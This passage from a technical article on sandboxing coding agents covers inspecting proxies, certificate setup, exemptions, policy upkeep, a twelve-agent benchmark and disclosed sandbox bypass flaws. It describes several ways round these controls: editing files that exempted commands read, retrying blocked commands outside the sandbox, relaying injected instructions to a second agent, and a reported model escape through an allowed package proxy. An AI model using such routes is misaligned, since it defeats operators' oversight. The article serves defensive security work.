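When a program connects to github.com over TLS, it checks that a certificate authority it trusts has signed the server's certificate. An inspecting proxy makes its own certificate for github.com and signs it with a private authority that no program trusts by default. The operator has to add that authority to the sandbox, and there is no single place to do so, because programs look in different places:

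| Program | Where it normally looks for trusted authorities |
|---|---|
| curl and git on Linux | the operating system's list |
| Node.js | a list built into the program |
| Python's requests library | a list in a separate package, certifi |
| Java | a file that comes with the Java installation |

Each of these has a setting for adding a certificate authority, but the settings have different names and formats. A project that uses JavaScript, Python and Java may need all of them. A container image that the agent builds has its own file system, so it needs the certificate too.

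If the operator misses one, the program reports a certificate error. A common quick fix is to turn off certificate checking. This does little harm inside the sandbox as long as the proxy checks the real server's certificate. But an agent may write the fix into the project's code, and the finished software will then skip the check in production, where no proxy does the checking.

The private key of the proxy's certificate authority also needs protection. Anyone who has it can impersonate any website to every program that trusts the authority. The operator should keep the key outside the sandbox and install the authority's certificate only in sandboxes, not in developers' everyday browsers.

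Some programs reject the proxy even after the operator has installed its certificate everywhere. These programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a certificate, key or authority that their developers chose in advance. Developers use pinning to detect interception, but it also blocks interception that the operator has authorised. Connections also fail when a server requires the client to identify itself with a certificate, because the proxy doesn't have the client's private key and can't complete the login.

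The operator can then block the program, change it, or exempt the host from decryption. An exemption leaves only the domain rule, which is acceptable for a host with one publisher. Exempting github.com would again allow the push to an attacker's repository.

### Tools that fail behind a proxy

Anthropic documents many of the programs that fail in Claude Code's local sandbox. Most of these failures come from sending all traffic through a proxy and happen even without decryption, so an operator with a plain domain allowlist also has to deal with them.

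| Program or traffic | What happens | Documented way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SSH and most database drivers | can't connect, even to an allowed host | run the command outside the sandbox |
| UDP, HTTP/3 and ping | can't leave the sandbox | run the command outside the sandbox |
| Git over SSH on macOS | fetches and pushes fail | switch to HTTPS, or run git's network commands outside |
| gh, gcloud and terraform on macOS | may fail to verify certificates | run them outside, or weaken network isolation if a custom decrypting proxy is in use |
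| Docker | doesn't work in the sandbox | run chosen Docker commands outside |
| AWS streaming uploads and pre-signed URLs signed with a masked key | the proxy rejects them | sign with an unmasked key |

Claude Code gives programs its proxy's address through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which tools like curl, npm and git over HTTPS read. A database driver that ignores these variables tries to connect directly and fails, because the sandbox has no direct route to the network. The resulting error usually looks like a broken network or a failed name lookup, so a developer may not suspect the sandbox. When the proxy refuses a host, the program gets a 403 error instead.

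The proxy carries only TCP connections, so it can't carry HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, which runs over UDP. Many HTTP/3 clients can fall back to an older version.

Anthropic links the certificate failures on macOS to tools written in Go, such as gh and terraform. On macOS, Go programs rely on the operating system to check certificates, and the sandbox probably blocks that request. The failure can occur even when the proxy doesn't decrypt any traffic.

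The AWS failures affect only users who mask their credentials by keeping a placeholder in the sandbox instead of a real key. The proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads, pre-signed URLs or requests that use SigV4A, a variant of AWS's signature, so it refuses any that the client signed with the placeholder. Users can have the proxy forward these requests instead, but AWS then rejects them. A user who needs a streaming upload has to put a real key in the sandbox, where an agent under prompt injection could read it.

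### Exemptions that reopen the network

The usual way around these failures is to run the program outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a user lists such commands in the excludedCommands setting. The commands then run with the user's full access to files and no network proxy.

On macOS, a user who keeps an SSH address for a repository may exclude git's fetch, pull and push commands. Anthropic points out that these excluded commands can reach any host. All four requests to github.com then bypass the proxy, including the push to an attacker's repository. Excluding gh is also risky, because gh runs with its stored GitHub credentials and can create issues and gists.

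An exemption can cover more than the user intended. If an exempted command reads a file in the project, the agent can change that file first. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers according to a file that the agent may be able to edit. Exempting a script in the working directory or a general-purpose interpreter such as Python creates the same problem.

Claude can also request an exemption itself by retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. In the ordinary interactive mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing permission rule matches the command. So if a user has approved all curl commands to avoid repeated prompts, and the proxy refuses a curl request to an unlisted host, Claude can run the same command outside the sandbox without a prompt. An administrator can turn off these retries. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't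 start, but a separate setting makes it exit instead.

Claude Code has two built-in proxies, one for HTTP and one for SOCKS, and sandboxed commands can connect to either. If the operator replaces only one with an inspecting proxy, a command can use the other, which still checks only hostnames. Claude Code also stops applying its own domain lists to traffic through the replacement, so the new proxy must enforce them.

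Exemptions should therefore be as narrow as possible. Anthropic notes that a tool that needs one more host or directory may work inside the sandbox if the user allows only that host or directory. If a command must run outside the sandbox, the user can add a rule that requires approval each time.

### Keeping the rules current

Path rules need more attention than domain rules because every new repository or API operation may require a change. NVIDIA's OpenShell tutorial describes the work as a cycle of failing, diagnosing, updating and verifying:

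1. The agent tries to push, and the proxy refuses the request and records its method, path and host.
2. The user finds the refusal in a dashboard or asks the sandboxed agent to explain it.
3. The user pastes the explanation into a second coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine and drafts a new policy.
4. The user reviews the draft and applies it. The sandbox loads the new network rules without restarting.
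5. The agent tries the push again, and the user checks that the dashboard now shows it as allowed.

The third step adds a risk because the tutorial has the user copy the explanation from the sandboxed agent's answer. If that agent is following injected instructions, its answer could pass them to the second agent, which may have much more access. The sandboxed agent could also request a wider rule than the task needs. Copying the entry from the proxy's log is safer, although code in the sandbox still determines the path that appears there.

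The user's review is the only check on the draft, and a reviewer can easily miss something in a long policy. NVIDIA's own sample has careful rules for git but lets Python programs send any request to github.com.

Updating an OpenShell policy also replaces the whole policy, according to NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, so a user who writes only the new rule loses the others. Rules that name programs need maintenance too. To unblock a program in NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, the user finds its exact path in the log, adds the path to an exported profile, checks and updates the profile, and reattaches the profile to the sandbox. If an upgrade moves the program, it may need another rule.

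Some of the work comes from changes the operator doesn't control. When a platform moves files to a new host, the proxy blocks the download until someone adds the new host to its policy. For example, GitHub's release files can now come from a storage host that NVIDIA's sample policy doesn't include.

Davidovich and colleagues found a similar problem with Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Their list of 205 domains omits Hugging Face's current download hosts, so the standard solution failed for one test task that needed a model from the site. The researchers got identical files from an older copy on Amazon S3, which their list allows through the wildcard *.amazonaws.com. An agent that finds the same workaround can finish the task, but this gives the operator a reason to keep a wildcard that also allows access to attackers' buckets.

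Old entries cause fewer complaints, so they tend to stay. The list still contains rubyforge.org, a Ruby project site that closed in 2014. A dead entry becomes a risk if someone untrustworthy controls the domain.

### How restrictions affected twelve coding agents

Davidovich and colleagues also provide the best evidence of what such restrictions cost in lost work. They tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs from a command line. Each agent consisted of a model and the program that runs it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

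- **Control:** the agent had full administrative (root) access, an unrestricted network and a writable file system.
- **Non-root:** the agent ran as an ordinary user, with no other important restriction.
- **High:** the agent ran as an ordinary user with further limits on its privileges. It could write only to its workspace and a few other directories, and could contact only the 205 domains and its own model provider.

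Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary errors. Under the high policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by 16 to 167 per cent across all 12 agents. The table includes the agents at both ends of each range and the agent that was most successful without restrictions. Costs are for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

| Agent's model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, high | Cost, control | Cost, high |
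|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Much of this loss is unrelated to the network. Success fell sharply when the agents lost root access. Two of the agents in the table did slightly better under the high policy than under the non-root one, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Of the seven tasks that were impossible under the high policy, six required writing to a protected directory, and only one failed because of the network limits alone.

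Excluding those seven tasks, average success was 72.5 per cent with no restrictions, 66.9 per cent without root access and 65.1 per cent under the high policy. The final drop was only 1.8 points, and it includes the effect of stricter file and privilege limits as well as the domain list.

The small loss is surprising, because the allowlist included only nine of the 30 domains that the standard solutions needed. For nearly every missing host, though, an equivalent file was available from an allowed domain. In one task, agents needed a statistics package from CRAN, the main archive for the R language. The proxy refused the request to CRAN's main mirrors in 31 of 36 attempts, and the agents then tried other sources until they found the package in an allowed Ubuntu repository.

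Such searches take time and money. The researchers examined 200 restricted runs of one agent on two tasks and found that the typical cost had roughly tripled on both, almost always because the agent was building a substitute for something the policy had blocked. Across the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent, and the share that ended in a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 per cent. Agents rarely gave up earlier than before.

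The researchers also counted the operations that the policy refused. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records under the high policy, 675 had at least one refusal. Network requests made up 5,250 of the 5,800 refusals. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and one run had 171. About 62 per cent of the network refusals were repeated attempts to reach a destination the proxy had already blocked in the same run.

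These counts don't show that the agents deliberately violated the policy. The agents didn't know what the policy allowed, and package installers often retry a failed download automatically. But an operator who sends an alert for every refusal will get many alerts about ordinary work.

An operator can predict much of the loss in task success before using an agent. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked under the high policy, average success fell from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. Running a project's usual build and tests through the proxy is therefore an easy way to find rules that would hinder an agent.

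The experiment measured a domain allowlist and didn't test rules about methods, paths or credentials. An inspecting proxy that allowed the same 205 domains would refuse at least as many requests, so it could cost more, especially for tasks that use git.

### Approval prompts

Operators can avoid writing some rules by asking users to approve each unfamiliar action, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. The company saw this approval fatigue within weeks of the product's launch.

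The 93 per cent figure shows that refusals are rare, which makes a dangerous request easy to approve out of habit. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, though, so the figure doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes.

Claude Code's local sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, according to Anthropic. With the sandbox on, the agent can read files, write in its workspace and run commands without asking, because the operating system enforces the limits. Anthropic doesn't report whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

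Anthropic found that experienced users let an agent's actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more often while it was working. Interrupting may catch an agent that has visibly gone off course, but it is less useful against a leak, which can take a single request.

Claude Code's auto mode gives many of these decisions to a second model. When auto mode is used with the sandbox, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the second model reviews the list and the command together. Approval opens those hosts only until the command finishes, so the allowlist doesn't grow with every task. Anthropic estimates that auto mode blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of actions in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. The company describes auto mode as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

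A path-aware proxy could easily bring the prompts back. If it prompted users for every new repository or API operation, they would have to judge more detailed requests more often. Writing a project's rules in advance takes longer, but the rules don't depend on a tired user's attention during the work.

### Flaws in the proxy itself

An inspecting proxy is an attractive target because it decrypts requests that often contain working credentials. It also checks the real server's certificate in place of the programs behind it, so a faulty check exposes all of them.

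*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) measured interception at Firefox's update servers, a group of e-commerce sites and the Cloudflare content delivery network, and examined popular antivirus programs and corporate network appliances. Nearly all the products made connections less secure, and many introduced severe vulnerabilities. The study didn't cover proxies for coding agents, which are newer but have the same difficult job of intercepting HTTPS.

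After files were stolen through its API, Anthropic wrote that its custom allowlist proxy "was the piece that failed", though the rule was also too broad. Two flaws in Claude Code's local sandbox are clearer examples of bad enforcement, because they let traffic reach hosts that the rules excluded.

The first flaw affected sandbox-runtime, the open-source package on which Anthropic builds the sandbox. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the package didn't properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. A user who chose the strictest list could therefore get no protection. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw, and Claude Code received the fix on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 1.8 out of 10. That score seems too low for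 someone who relied on an empty list to keep an agent offline.

Researcher Aonan Guan found the second flaw, which let a connection to an unlisted host pass the proxy's check. It had been present since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* dates the Claude Code fix to 31 March 2026, so users were exposed for more than five months. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it on 3 April.

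Guan's main complaint was about disclosure. Anthropic didn't mention the second flaw in its release notes or give it a CVE identifier, the standard public label for a vulnerability. The first flaw's identifier was listed under sandbox-runtime, a package many Claude Code users have never heard of. An operator who reads only the product's release notes could have missed both flaws, so keeping a proxy secure also means following its components.

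On 13 October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported an unfixed flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. Researchers at the security company AIR found that an agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates to make an approved server pass data to an attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker directly, so its network filter detected only permitted traffic. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix.

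Vercel has since offered $1 million in a challenge to break its sandbox. The company acknowledged in its announcement that an agent doesn't have to break out of its virtual machine if the network controls fail to block one route. Other software on the allowlist can also provide that route. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its sandbox in July 2026 through a vulnerability in an allowed package proxy.

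Operators can catch some of these failures by testing the controls before each session. Before every agent started, Davidovich and colleagues ran probes that attempted forbidden actions, tried to get around the restrictions, or checked that permitted actions still worked. If a required probe failed, they discarded the sandbox and began again. A simple request to an unlisted host would have revealed the first sandbox-runtime flaw, but not the Vercel flaw or the second sandbox-runtime flaw, which needed a specially prepared request.

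### Costs by type of control

The table compares the controls an operator might apply to a shared host. The needs in each row are in addition to those in the rows above it.

| Control | What it needs | What may break | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | a proxy that all traffic must use, and a list of hosts | tools that ignore proxy settings; UDP; downloads from unlisted hosts | the operator, or the vendor of a preset list, when hosts change |
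| Method | TLS termination, and a certificate that every program trusts | programs with pinned or client certificates; git fetches; GraphQL queries; npm's security check | the operator, mainly for certificates and exemptions |
| Path and operation | rules for each repository or API, and a parser for GraphQL | work in a new repository; redirected downloads; new API operations | the operator for each project, and the proxy's developer when an API changes |
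| Identity | a record of the expected credential for each host, or a platform that accepts a header naming the permitted tenant | legitimate use of a second account; some signed downloads; some AWS requests if the proxy also replaces credentials | the operator and whoever issues the credentials, and the platform if it checks the header |
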